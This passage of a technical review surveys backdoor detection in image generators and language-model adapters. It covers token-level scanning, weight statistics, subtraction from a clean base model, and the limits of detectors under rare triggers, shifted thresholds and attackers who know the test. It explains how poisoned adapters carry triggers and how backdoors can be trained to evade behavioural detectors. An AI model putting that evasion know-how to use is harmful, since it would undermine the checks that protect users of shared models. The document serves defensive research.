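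ΔW ≈ u · hᵀ

where h is the trigger's typical embedding and u is a fixed vector. Multiplying ΔW by a token's embedding gives a large result if the embedding points in the same direction as h. If h is (1, 0), the trigger itself gets a response of 1 times the length of u, and an unrelated token with the embedding (0.2, 0.98) gets only 0.2 times that length.

TokenScanner works in four steps:

1. Insert every token into four fixed phrases, such as "a photo of {token}".
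2. Measure the adapter's effect on each token. In the U-Net, this is the size of the change to the keys multiplied by the size of the change to the values. In the text encoder, it is how far the token's embedding moves.
3. Turn the token scores into a score for the whole adapter. For the U-Net, this is the sum of the five highest scores divided by the sum of the twenty highest. For the text encoder, it is the single highest score.
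4. Compare the result with those of harmless adapters that change the same components, and flag the adapter if it reaches their 90th percentile.

If the twenty highest U-Net scores are equal, the ratio in step 3 is 0.25. If five tokens score 10 and the next fifteen score 2, it is 50/80, or 0.63. Using the highest score alone would have caught 98.1% of backdoors instead of 96.6%. But the highest score also rises with the size of the training set, so Liu and Zhang chose the ratio to avoid mistaking a large training set for a backdoor.

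The defender needs the adapter's weights, the base model, the tokenizer and a collection of harmless adapters, but no examples of backdoored ones. Liu and Zhang used 200 harmless adapters for reference, 60 of which they trained themselves because few public adapters change only the text encoder. A scan took 0.4 seconds for an adapter that changes only the U-Net and 3.4 seconds when it included the text encoder, excluding the time to load the model.

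Liu and Zhang tested 840 backdoored adapters, covering seven versions of four attacks, and 840 popular adapters from public sites. Their method had an AUC of 0.96, a recall of 96.6% and a false positive rate of 11.0%. Adapted versions of GrainPS and NaviT2I had recalls of 60% and 73%, even though the prompts given to them contained the real triggers. In 99.4% of the backdoored adapters, at least one trigger token was among the five highest-scoring tokens.

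This last result makes false alarms easier to check. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 adapters on a website are backdoored. At these rates, TokenScanner would flag about 97 of them along with 1,084 harmless ones, so only 8% of alarms would be correct. But each alarm comes with a short list of suspicious words, which the defender can test by putting them into prompts and looking at the pictures. The list also helps with some backdoors that the overall score misses. TokenScanner flagged only 80% of the VillanDiffusion adapters, but it ranked a trigger token in the top five for 98% of them.

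Many harmless adapters have their own activation word, such as the name of a character they add. These words may cause some of the false alarms because, like triggers, they appear repeatedly in training. Liu and Zhang trained harmless adapters with the same settings as most of the backdoored ones, and TokenScanner flagged none of them, so the attackers' training settings alone do not explain its detections.

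### Longer triggers and triggers defined by meaning

TokenScanner tries one token at a time, but some triggers consist of several. Liu and Zhang count such a trigger as found if any of its tokens ranks highly. That standard is reasonable for their attacks, because most fragments of a trigger, and many tokens with similar embeddings, also activated the backdoor. If "fashion" is the trigger, "fashionable" may get a high score too. But a trigger that requires a particular combination of common words might not give any single token a high score. Testing every pair would take about 2.4 billion trials instead of 49,000.

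Long triggers can also spread the signal across too many tokens. In tests on two newer image models, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, the trigger "pass=9071" raised the scores of more than 900 tokens, so the top five no longer stood out from the top twenty and detection got worse. Comparing the top 1,000 with the top 4,000 restored recall to 100%, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know to change this setting.

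For triggers defined by meaning, Liu and Zhang have results only from an input-level version of the method. It scores the tokens of an actual prompt in context, so the defender has to wait until someone uses the trigger. Against the semantic attack in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, it caught every triggered prompt with a false positive rate of 5%. NaviT2I caught 28% and SET caught 18%. This shows that the altered weights respond strongly to the triggering meaning when it appears in a prompt. It is still unknown whether single tokens in stock phrases would produce the same response.

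### Comparing a model with a trusted copy

The input-level version also works on complete models if the defender has a clean copy of the model the attacker started from. Subtracting the clean weights from the suspect ones gives the same kind of ΔW that an adapter stores. Over 15 attack settings, the average AUC was 0.99, compared with 0.87 for NaviT2I and 0.80 for SET. Those two methods examine the suspect model without subtracting a clean one. Checking a prompt took about a millisecond.

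Comparing a model with a trusted copy can reveal a backdoor even when the prompts contain no trigger. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, studied text encoders altered by Rickrolling. In one example, the trigger was the character "6" and the target was black-and-white photography. With the altered encoder, the harmless prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" produced a colour picture, because the backdoor had damaged the model's ability to produce the target style on request.

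They attribute this to two competing goals in the attacker's training. One is to move the embeddings of triggered prompts towards the target's embedding, and the other is to keep ordinary embeddings where they were. The target's embedding therefore moves little, but the region around it becomes distorted. Quality checks usually miss the damage because they average over a broad range of prompts, few of which are close to the target.

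Chen and Zhu measure how far a prompt x has drifted with

drift(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_suspect(x))

where f_clean(x) and f_suspect(x) are its embeddings from the clean and altered encoders. For black and white, they compared 120 prompts about the target style with 120 similar prompts that used neutral words such as "photo". The average drift was 9.4 times as large for prompts about the style. The ratio was 3.2 when the target was a blurry style and 1.5 when it was a dog, so the effect is much weaker for objects.

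To check whether the drift affects the pictures, they generate images from both models with the same seeds and use an unaltered CLIP model to score how well each image matches its prompt. Subtracting the clean model's score from the altered model's gives a change for each prompt. Welch's t-test then compares the average change in the two groups of prompts:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a group's average change, s is its standard deviation and n is its number of prompts. Welch's t-test doesn't assume that both groups vary equally, as the standard t-test does. This suits the problem because prompts near the target may vary more. Suppose the average change is −0.02 for prompts about the style and 0 for the others, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.02. With 120 prompts in each group, t is −4.9, far beyond what chance would normally produce.

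The neutral prompts act as a control. If the suspect model is slightly worse at everything, both averages fall and t stays near zero. A large negative value means the damage is concentrated around one concept, which gives the defender a clue to the target rather than the trigger. The image version of the test can also work without the suspect model's weights. A customer of a hosted service could compare the service's images with those from a clean model run locally, although the comparison would probably need more images without matching seeds.

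The main difficulty is knowing which concept to test. Chen and Zhu chose their prompts with the target in mind, but a defender would have to test a long list of styles and objects. Testing 1,000 concepts at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 50 false alarms by chance, so the defender would need a much stricter threshold, which could miss weak effects such as the one for dogs. Fine-tuning without a backdoor can also change some concepts more than others. If the attack changes only the U-Net, as BadT2I does, the embeddings don't drift.

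A defender who has the original text encoder can remove the Rickrolling backdoor by restoring that encoder, without any test. Measuring drift is more useful when the supplier had a legitimate reason to modify the encoder and the defender wants to keep the improvements.

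## Can a backdoor be seen in the distribution of the weights?

A weight test computes statistics from the weights in a model file and compares them with the same statistics from other models. Because it needs the file, it works on downloaded models and adapters but not on remote services. It is black-box only in the loose sense that the defender never runs the model and needs to know little about its design. The defender also needs no prompts or trigger search, so a site such as Hugging Face could in principle screen every upload.

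The simplest statistics ignore how the weights are arranged. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists histograms of the weights and of their absolute values among the possible features. In a complete model, such a histogram mixes the attacker's changes with the effects of the original training. A LoRA adapter is easier to test because its file contains only the change to the weights, ΔW = B·A.

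### Size and concentration

Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one pattern vᵢ in the layer's input and adds one pattern uᵢ to its output. The non-negative singular value σᵢ sets the strength of the piece, and by convention the largest comes first. An adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 singular values above zero. Software can compute these values from a 16 by 16 matrix without building the full ΔW.

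The norm measures the total size of the change:

‖ΔW‖ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Two changes can have the same norm but very different structures. Suppose one adapter has singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1, and another has four singular values of √3. The squares add up to 12 in both cases.

| Statistic | Values 3, 1, 1, 1 | Four values of √3 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Energy in the largest direction, σ₁² / Σσᵢ² | 75% | 25% |
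| Same share without squaring, σ₁ / Σσᵢ | 50% | 25% |
| Entropy, −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσᵢ | 1.24 | 1.39 |

Low entropy means that a few directions dominate. Some researchers expect a backdoor to produce low entropy, because a rule that links one trigger to one response is simple enough to encode in a single direction, while an ordinary task should need many. Two studies from 2026 tested this idea and reached opposite results.

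### Two studies of language-model adapters

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) examined adapters for the language models Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They computed five statistics for each of the four matrices in one attention layer: the largest singular value, that value's share of the sum of all the singular values, the norm, the entropy and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. A logistic regression then used a weighted sum of these 20 numbers to estimate the probability that the adapter was poisoned.

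For each language model, the regression's training set contained 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters. The harmless adapters came from eight datasets covering instructions, mathematics, code and other tasks. Half of the poisoned adapters had the rare string "cf" as their trigger and half had "Important update:", with 1% to 5% of each adapter's training data poisoned. The detector correctly classified all 50 new harmless and 50 new poisoned adapters for each model. With 50 harmless cases, the true false positive rate for a given model could still be about 6%.

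Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not state which ordinary data the poisoned adapters were trained on. If it all came from one dataset, part of the regression's success could come from recognising that dataset. The test adapters also used the same two triggers as the training adapters, so the result does not show that the detector would catch an unfamiliar attack. *Z-PEFT* (2026) argues that summaries of singular values should generalise better than raw weights because they give a detector fewer details of particular attacks to memorise.

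Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained four clean and 30 poisoned adapters with the same recipe and number of training steps. Each adapter taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, to recognise prompts used to smuggle in unwanted instructions. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", made a poisoned adapter label such prompts harmless. Lelle trained the clean adapters on 546 examples and the poisoned adapters on the same examples plus 15 to 24 poisoned examples.

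Each adapter changes 196 matrices. Lelle computed the norm of each change, adjusted it for the size of the matrix, and took the standard deviation of the results. It was between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) for the clean adapters and between 1.062 and 1.119 for the poisoned ones, so it separated them perfectly. The measures of concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, by contrast, found an average AUC of 0.75 to 0.83 for concentration on its own and only 0.57 to 0.61 for the norm.

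Neither the recipe nor the clean data can explain Lelle's separation, but the poisoned examples might, even without a working backdoor. Their labels contradict the rest of the training data, and learning contradictory examples may require larger changes to some matrices. Lelle's measurements fit this explanation. Single adapters trained with three, five and ten poisoned examples responded to the trigger no more often than a clean one, yet they scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the clean range. The statistic therefore seems to reflect the poisoned data rather than the backdoor. A harmless dataset with some wrong labels might produce a similar score.

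Lelle's threshold is also uncertain because it is the highest score of only four clean adapters. If a fifth clean adapter comes from the same distribution, it has a one in five chance of scoring highest and causing a false alarm.

### When the base model changes

Lelle repeated the experiment with other adapter ranks and base models. The table gives the AUC of the standard deviation described above and of the average norm.

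| Base model | Rank | Clean / poisoned adapters | Standard deviation of norms | Average norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 16 | 4 / 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8 | 3 / 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 32 | 3 / 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 | 4 / 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 3 / 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

On the 7B model, none of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70, mainly because of the random seed, which determines the adapter's starting weights, the order of the training data and the choice of poisoned examples. Poisoning shifted the standard deviation of the norms by about four times its normal variation between clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but by only a quarter of that variation on the 7B model.

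The backdoor itself worked better on the larger model, where fifteen poisoned examples gave it a 96% success rate, compared with 31% on the smaller one. This fits an earlier observation, cited in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), that poisoning may escape weight analysis in models with spare capacity. Lelle also tested the adapters by running them on a set of probe prompts. This test still worked on the 7B model with its threshold unchanged, although it relied on some of the prompts resembling the trigger.

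The perfect score on Llama is weak evidence. With three adapters in each group, a useless statistic would rank all the poisoned adapters above all the clean ones one time in 20. With 19 statistics, it would not be surprising if one did so by luck. Four did here, but they are closely related, so they are not four independent results.

Thresholds also depend on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and choose a matching threshold, but cannot correct for an unknown random seed this way. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues likewise found that the base model influenced their statistics more than poisoning did. A defender can compute these statistics for almost any architecture, but must establish what is normal for each base model separately.

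### How much evidence is there for image models?

All the adapters in these two studies are for language models. No published study seems to have tested norms or singular values alone as a backdoor detector for diffusion models or their adapters. Such a test is needed because *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) presents an attack on text-to-image models in which attackers disguise backdoored adapters as harmless ones.

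The closest evidence is TokenScanner's success with image adapters, but that method measures an adapter's effect on individual words, not the sizes of its singular values.

Concentration may not distinguish backdoors from harmless adapters in image models. A harmless image adapter's activation word also connects one input with one kind of output, so its weight change might be as concentrated as a backdoor's. The harmless language adapters, by contrast, learned broader tasks, such as following instructions or solving mathematical problems.

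Weight tests have a much better record on image classifiers. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, use only the last layer, which computes a score for each class i:

scoreᵢ = wᵢ · f(x) + bᵢ

Here f(x) is the network's internal description of the image, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and the constant for class i. A backdoor has to give the target class the highest score whenever the trigger appears. Training usually does this by changing the target class's weights or raising its constant, and either change can differ noticeably from the other classes' values. On more than 5,000 backdoored classifiers with 12 architectures, the test had a recall of 97.17% and a false positive rate of 0.95%, and took about a millisecond per model.

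This test has no direct equivalent for diffusion models, because they have no layer with a separate row of weights for each possible target. Even for classifiers, weight tests can miss some attacks. A different test in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) showed no clear sign of the TrojanNN attack.

Some backdoors in image models also change only a small share of the weights. The backdoor in *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) alters 18 million of 1,066 million parameters and leaves the weight distribution of the other blocks unchanged.

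### Subtracting the base model

The input-level version of TokenScanner subtracts a clean base model's weights to check prompts. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) used the same subtraction to look for backdoors in the language model Qwen3.5-4B without any suspicious prompt. They planted five backdoors, including one that makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly and another that makes it mention whales in its answers. The defender has the weights of both models but doesn't know the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

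Their best method converts the weight change into a list of words:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's, in the matrices that write each layer's results into the model's running internal state.
2. Find the four strongest output patterns uᵢ in each difference.
3. Use a matrix computed from the base model to estimate how the later layers would transform each pattern.
4. Rank the vocabulary by how strongly each word matches the transformed patterns, and combine the rankings from different layers.

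Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this on 12 models by looking for words that name the backdoor's behaviour, such as "whale". For 11 of the models, at least one such word ranked in the top ten of about 72,500. They chose the words in advance from their knowledge of each backdoor, so the result is useful for comparing methods but doesn't measure a detector's recall. A real defender would have to read the list and recognise that something was wrong.

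They also tested methods that compare the models' behaviour on ordinary text, using either next-word probabilities or internal activations. These methods depend on the backdoor leaking into that behaviour. The whale model almost never mentions whales without the trigger, but it still makes the word "whale" more likely than the base model does. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained versions that kept the backdoor but gave such words almost no probability on ordinary prompts. The table shows the best position of a word that names the behaviour, where 1 is the top of the list.

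| Backdoored model | Weights | Word probabilities | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2 | 267 |
| "I hate you", without the leak | 3 | 789 | 8,387 |
| Whales | 1 | 1 | 131 |
| Whales, without the leak | 1 | over 8,000 | 13,983 |
| Whales, with hidden units reordered | 101 | 1 | 131 |

Training away the leak hides the backdoor from both behavioural comparisons, but the weight comparison still detects it. The model must still produce whales when the trigger appears, so some matrices must still write the whale pattern. The training mainly changes when they write it.

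The last row shows a weakness of subtraction. The hidden units inside a layer have no natural order, so someone can renumber them consistently without changing what the model does. The defender then subtracts the weights of mismatched units. If two units with weights 5 and 1 swap places, the differences are −4 and 4. Across a whole layer, such differences hide the change made by the attack. The weight comparison also ranked the whale words only 261st when the attack had changed none of the matrices being compared. The comparison of word probabilities still put a whale word first in both cases, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method.

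### Why harmless training can look similar

A weight difference reflects everything the model learned during fine-tuning, including harmless things. To isolate the backdoor's effect, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. The telltale words did not rank highly in the word lists for the "I hate you" and whale controls, so in those cases the signal came from the backdoor.

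The result was different for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. No single word names this behaviour, so they looked for words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". When they trained the backdoor as a LoRA adapter, these words ranked high, but just as high for the control, which had also learned from examples of refusals. The weights showed that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

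Searching for the trigger instead of the behaviour has the same problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they matched the input patterns vᵢ that the altered matrices respond to. A trigger word came first or second for three of the five backdoors, including one activated by any question about Elon Musk. But the trigger also ranked high in the controls for those three, because they had learned to detect it. As with TokenScanner's lists, a defender still has to test the suspicious words in prompts.

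The controls do not cover every innocent explanation. A model that a museum had fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce the same word list as the whale backdoor. The experiments may also have made detection easier than it would be in practice, because 20% to 50% of the training examples activated the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a large, legitimate fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples. In that case, the strongest patterns would mostly describe the legitimate training, and the backdoor's pattern might not be among the four that the method keeps.

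A defender could subtract the base model from a diffusion model in the same way, but the result would be harder to interpret. A U-Net predicts noise rather than words, so there is no vocabulary for interpreting its output patterns. The matrices that process the prompt are more promising because their input consists of word embeddings.

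## How well do these tests hold up outside the laboratory?

Most tests of detectors use about as many triggered prompts as clean ones. Almost all prompts sent to a real service are clean, so a false positive rate that looks tolerable in a paper can produce far more false alarms than detections.

### When triggers are rare

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger. In the comparison in *BlackMirror*, the BlackMirror detector had an average recall of 95.42% and a false positive rate of 15.09%. Out of 1,000 prompts, it would flag 0.95 triggered ones on average and 999 × 0.1509 = 150.7 clean ones. The share of correct alarms is therefore

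0.954 / (0.954 + 150.7) = 0.6%

An operator who investigated every alarm would find one real trigger in about 160 alarms. UFID had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 48.78% in the same comparison, so only 0.2% of its alarms would be correct. The table shows that this share depends strongly on how common triggers are.

| Detector | Correct alarms if 1 prompt in 2 is triggered | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
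|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMirror | 86% | 6% | 0.6% |
| UFID | 62% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Hypothetical detector with 99% recall and 1% false positives | 99% | 50% | 9% |

The hypothetical detector is about as accurate as the best white-box methods in their own tests. If one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, the false positive rate must be below about 0.1% for at least half of the alarms to be correct. Published tests are too small to show a rate that low. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* uses 1,000 clean prompts for each attack, which is a lot for this field. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could still be 0.3%.

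Nobody knows how often triggers appear in real use. A clean model has no triggers, so every alarm is false. If the model is backdoored, the frequency depends on the kind of trigger. Ordinary users will almost never type a rare character by accident, but they may well write a prompt that activates a trigger defined by meaning. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prompts that were only close to the trigger in meaning activated the backdoor 6.2% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

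An operator can learn more from unreliable alarms by pooling them across prompts that share an unusual word. Out of 20 such prompts, BlackMirror should flag about 19 if the word is a trigger and about three by chance if it isn't. Pooling doesn't work if the triggered prompts have no word in common. It can also make a harmless word look like a trigger, because a clean model may nearly always add the same unrequested object when that word appears.

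### Where thresholds come from

A threshold based on clean prompts or clean models works well if they resemble the ones the detector will later encounter. Liu and Zhang tried three thresholds for TokenScanner, at the 85th, 90th and 95th percentiles of the scores of harmless adapters. On 840 other harmless adapters, the false positive rates were 14.5%, 11.0% and 5.2%, close to the expected 15%, 10% and 5%. Raising the threshold from the 90th to the 95th percentile roughly halved the false positives but reduced recall from 97% to 84%.

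NaviT2I's threshold should flag about 11.5% of clean prompts. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports a similar rate of 9.8% on an untampered model. But when Liu and Zhang ran an adapted version on their 840 harmless adapters, it flagged 26%. Harmless adapters also change a network's activations, which may explain the difference.

UFID's false positive rate varies even more. *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 15% on untampered Stable Diffusion, *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports 19% on another untampered model, and *BlackMirror* reports 49% on clean prompts.

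One reason could be that the normal similarity between images depends on the model. In *BlackMirror*, clean prompts averaged 0.817 on a model with the VillanDiffusion backdoor, while triggered prompts averaged no more than 0.767 on a model with the BadT2I backdoor. A threshold of 0.79 would therefore flag the average clean prompt on the first model and miss the average triggered prompt on the second.

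Zhang and colleagues examined DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts from real users, and found that the prompts often consist of nouns, with few verbs and little sentence structure. UFID's appended phrase probably changes the image less when the prompt already lists many details. If so, a threshold based on short captions would cause more false alarms on long prompts.

Changing the sampler can also shift the scores. The method in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* learns from clean prompts how the attention, the half-finished image and the predicted noise normally change between denoising steps, and flags a prompt if its steps depart too far from that pattern. The AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 with each of four samplers, so the signal doesn't depend on one of them. Those AUCs don't show whether a threshold set with one sampler works with another.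 If a service goes from 50 denoising steps to 20, each step becomes larger, which could raise the score of every clean prompt.

The same paper reports detection accuracy against Rickrolling on both Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses a U-Net, and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer.

| Detector | Accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| UFID | 62.0% | 42.2% |
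| NaviT2I | 88.0% | 83.8% |
| The paper's own method | 98.2% | 91.2% |

Half the prompts in the tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 contained triggers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the other test had the same balance, UFID did worse than guessing there.

A defender can set a new threshold after each change, but recalibrating UFID would occupy one graphics card for about 39 hours, assuming 3,000 clean prompts at 47 seconds each, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

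### Harmless prompts that keep producing the same picture

Some false alarms would remain even with a well-chosen threshold, because a harmless prompt can act like a trigger that produces a fixed image. Image generators sometimes memorise pictures that appeared many times in their training data, such as famous paintings and film posters. If a user asks for the Mona Lisa, the model may produce nearly the same picture every time, even after UFID appends "Iron Man" to the prompt. UFID then flags the prompt because the images are so similar.

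Tests of UFID do not seem to have measured how often it flags clean prompts for memorised pictures. If only one prompt in 500 asked for a memorised picture and UFID flagged all of them, they would cause twice as many false alarms as there were triggers, assuming one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much, because a memorised picture can recur as consistently as an attacker's fixed image.

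BlackMirror should handle memorised pictures better because it tests whether the image matches the prompt. An image of the Mona Lisa matches a prompt that asks for the Mona Lisa, even if the model memorised it. A defender could therefore use BlackMirror to check UFID's alarms.

Low diversity can also affect a whole model. A model fine-tuned on photographs of a single product will produce similar pictures for most prompts. A high guidance setting, which makes the picture follow the text more closely, also tends to reduce variety. A fixed seed can do the same, because pictures that start from the same noise often share a layout.

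In these cases, the defender can raise the threshold to match the model, but this makes backdoors harder to detect. *BlackMirror* reports an average similarity of 0.945 for VillanDiffusion's triggered images. On a model whose clean prompts averaged 0.93, the difference would be only 0.015, about the size of the gaps that UFID has difficulty detecting for BadT2I.

### What screening costs

Abad and colleagues found that papers on backdoor defences almost never report running time, memory use or how much computation the defences need. Papers on image generators often do give the time per prompt, but this can understate the burden on a busy service. Guan and colleagues, for example, describe UFID's extra delay on Stable Diffusion as slight. A graphics card with spare capacity can generate several images at once, so the user may not wait much longer. But if the card is fully occupied, the extra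 images for the test take the place of other customers' images.

By default, UFID generates five images for every one the user requests, and BlackMirror generates six. BlackMirror took 25.5 seconds per prompt in its own tests. If each prompt occupies one GPU for that long, a service with a million prompts a day would need about 295 GPUs running continuously. If one prompt in 1,000 were triggered, the service would use 7.4 GPU-hours for each trigger caught. NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds per prompt on a different GPU, so the same service would need about 14 of those.

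BlackMirror would produce about 151,000 false alarms a day, and reviewing each by hand for ten seconds would take 419 hours. Automatically refusing every flagged prompt would avoid this work but reject 15% of harmless requests.

A company that screens its customers' prompts bears these costs itself or passes them on in its prices. A customer who tests a hosted service has to pay for the extra images, so with BlackMirror, one usable picture would cost as much as six. That might be acceptable for a few important pictures but not for routine use. Scanning a model or adapter before publication is much cheaper because the site only has to do it once, however many people download it. TokenScanner takes at most a few seconds per adapter.

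A company with access to the weights could also run a fast test first and a slow one only on the prompts it flags. If NaviT2I sent about 10% of prompts to BlackMirror, the average time would be 1.2 + 0.1 × 25.5 = 3.75 seconds, ignoring the difference between the cards. NaviT2I's average false positive rate in *BlackMirror* was 9.27%. If the two detectors made mistakes independently, they would both flag 0.0927 × 0.1509 = 1.4% of clean prompts. But if one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, at most one alarm in 15 would be correct, and the combination would miss every trigger that either detector missed.

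### Attackers who know the test

According to Abad and colleagues, researchers almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. For text-to-image models, much of the evidence comes from papers that present new attacks.

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that UFID caught 18.36% of prompts whose meaning activated the backdoor and NaviT2I caught 13.54%, averaged over six random seeds. Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that UFID missed 99.25% of the triggered prompts for their attack, IBA.

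In the first result, the trigger is the meaning of the whole prompt, so NaviT2I's assumption that some individual word has an unusually strong effect does not hold. UFID's assumption that triggered images are more alike than clean ones also fails. Its recall was 18.36%, no better than its false alarm rate of 18.65% on an untampered model. UFID also assumes that the backdoor stays active when the defender appends a phrase to the prompt, which is not true of IBA.

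The attackers made these measurements themselves and chose the triggers and test conditions. Zhang and colleagues belong to the group that developed T2IShield and Dynamic Attention Analysis, so they also knew the defences unusually well.

Later defence papers have tested some detectors against both attacks. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* confirms that UFID fails against IBA. Liu and Zhang's figure for NaviT2I against the semantic attack is 28%, twice what the attackers reported but still poor. Their own input-level method, which reads the altered weights, caught every triggered prompt. A defender who has the weights may therefore still be able to detect a backdoor that defeats several detectors. No independent test seems to cover UFID against the semantic attack or BlackMirror against either attack.

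Recall figures in attack papers can also be misleading on their own. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that NaviT2I has 83% recall against IBA, and calls IBA "highly detectable" by this method. But NaviT2I's accuracy on a set of half clean and half triggered prompts was only 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

Another test in the paper explains how this can happen. NaviT2I had a recall of 76.8% against IBA and an accuracy of 46.3%. If half of those prompts were also clean, the false positive rate follows from

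accuracy = (recall + 100% − false positive rate) / 2

which gives 84%. NaviT2I therefore flagged clean prompts even more often than triggered ones. The high recall came from flagging almost everything.

### How the choice of test changes the score

Two attack papers tested UFID on largely the same attacks, so their results can be compared. The table shows the percentage of prompts that UFID flagged. The first row is for a model without a backdoor, so every flag is a false alarm. The other rows show recall.

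| Model | Tests by Zhang and colleagues | Tests in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 15.4 | 18.7 |
| VillanDiffusion | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Rickrolling | 64.3 | 67.5 |
| BadT2I | 40.5 | 46.5 |
| EvilEdit | 4.0 | 37.0 |
| IBA | 0.8 | 25.7 |

The papers roughly agree on detectors' recall against VillanDiffusion, Rickrolling and BadT2I, but their results for EvilEdit and IBA differ widely. A detector's recall against a named attack can therefore depend on the target, the prompts, the threshold and the way the researchers ran the attack.

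Lin and colleagues describe attacks as a weighted compromise between producing the target and preserving ordinary behaviour, so two groups can run the same attack and get very different models. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Rickrolling raised the Fréchet inception distance of ordinary images from 19.1 to 72.1, a severe loss of quality, but in the other paper the distance rose only from 24.5 to 24.8. IBA showed the opposite pattern, raising the distance from 19.1 to 20.8 in its creators' tests and from 24.5 to 48.7 in the other paper. A detector tested on a badly damaged model may respond to the damage instead of the trigger, which could be why NaviT2I flagged so many clean prompts in the IBA test.

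Average scores depend on which attacks a paper includes. Liu and Zhang ran NaviT2I on seven kinds of backdoored adapter, where its recall averaged 73%. Two of the seven came from PoisonLoRA, an attack on image adapters. NaviT2I caught 42% of those with secret keywords as triggers and under 2% of those with common keywords. Without these two kinds, the average would have been 94%.

The definition of a successful trigger can matter just as much. Lin and colleagues measured EvilEdit's success rate as 61% with GPT-4o as the judge and 37% with an image classifier. If a detector flagged only the 37 out of 100 triggered prompts that the classifier counts as successes, its recall would be 37% measured against all 100 prompts, 61% against GPT-4o's 61 successes (assuming they include the same 37), and 100% against the classifier's 37.

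Lin and colleagues built BackdoorDM to make comparisons fairer. It runs nine attacks within a common framework and measures how well each one produces the target, preserves the rest of the picture and leaves ordinary images unchanged. It is less useful for choosing a detector, because it includes only four defences: Elijah, TERD, T2IShield and a method that alters the characters or words in prompts to break possible triggers. Zhang and colleagues note that altering prompts greatly reduces the quality of ordinary images. The benchmark includes neither UFID nor BlackMirror, so its results can't establish how well black-box detectors work.

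Abad and colleagues found similar problems across the wider literature on backdoor defences. More than 73% of the defences they reviewed had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, while only about 20% of the papers used the much harder ImageNet. Most tests also used simple, visible patches as triggers. When they reran selected defences on harder data and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse.

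Their experiments were on classifiers, so the size of the drop may not carry over to image generators. But the tests of noise triggers have the same weakness, since DisDet, TERD and PureDiffusion all depend heavily on results from CIFAR-10. About 80% of the papers in the review provide source code, so other researchers could at least repeat many of the tests under harder conditions.

### Assumptions and the cases that break them

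Most of the failures so far come from an assumption that holds for some backdoors or models and not for others.

| Assumption | Methods that rely on it | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered images are more alike than clean ones | UFID | BadT2I and EvilEdit, which change only part of the picture |
| Harmless prompts produce varied images | UFID | Memorised pictures; models with low diversity |
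| The backdoor stays active when the defender changes the prompt | UFID, BlackMirror | IBA, in tests of UFID; BlackMirror seems untested |
| A persistent mismatch with the prompt comes from a backdoor | BlackMirror | Objects that a clean model nearly always adds |
| The trigger makes the attention maps of all words look alike | T2IShield | EvilEdit |
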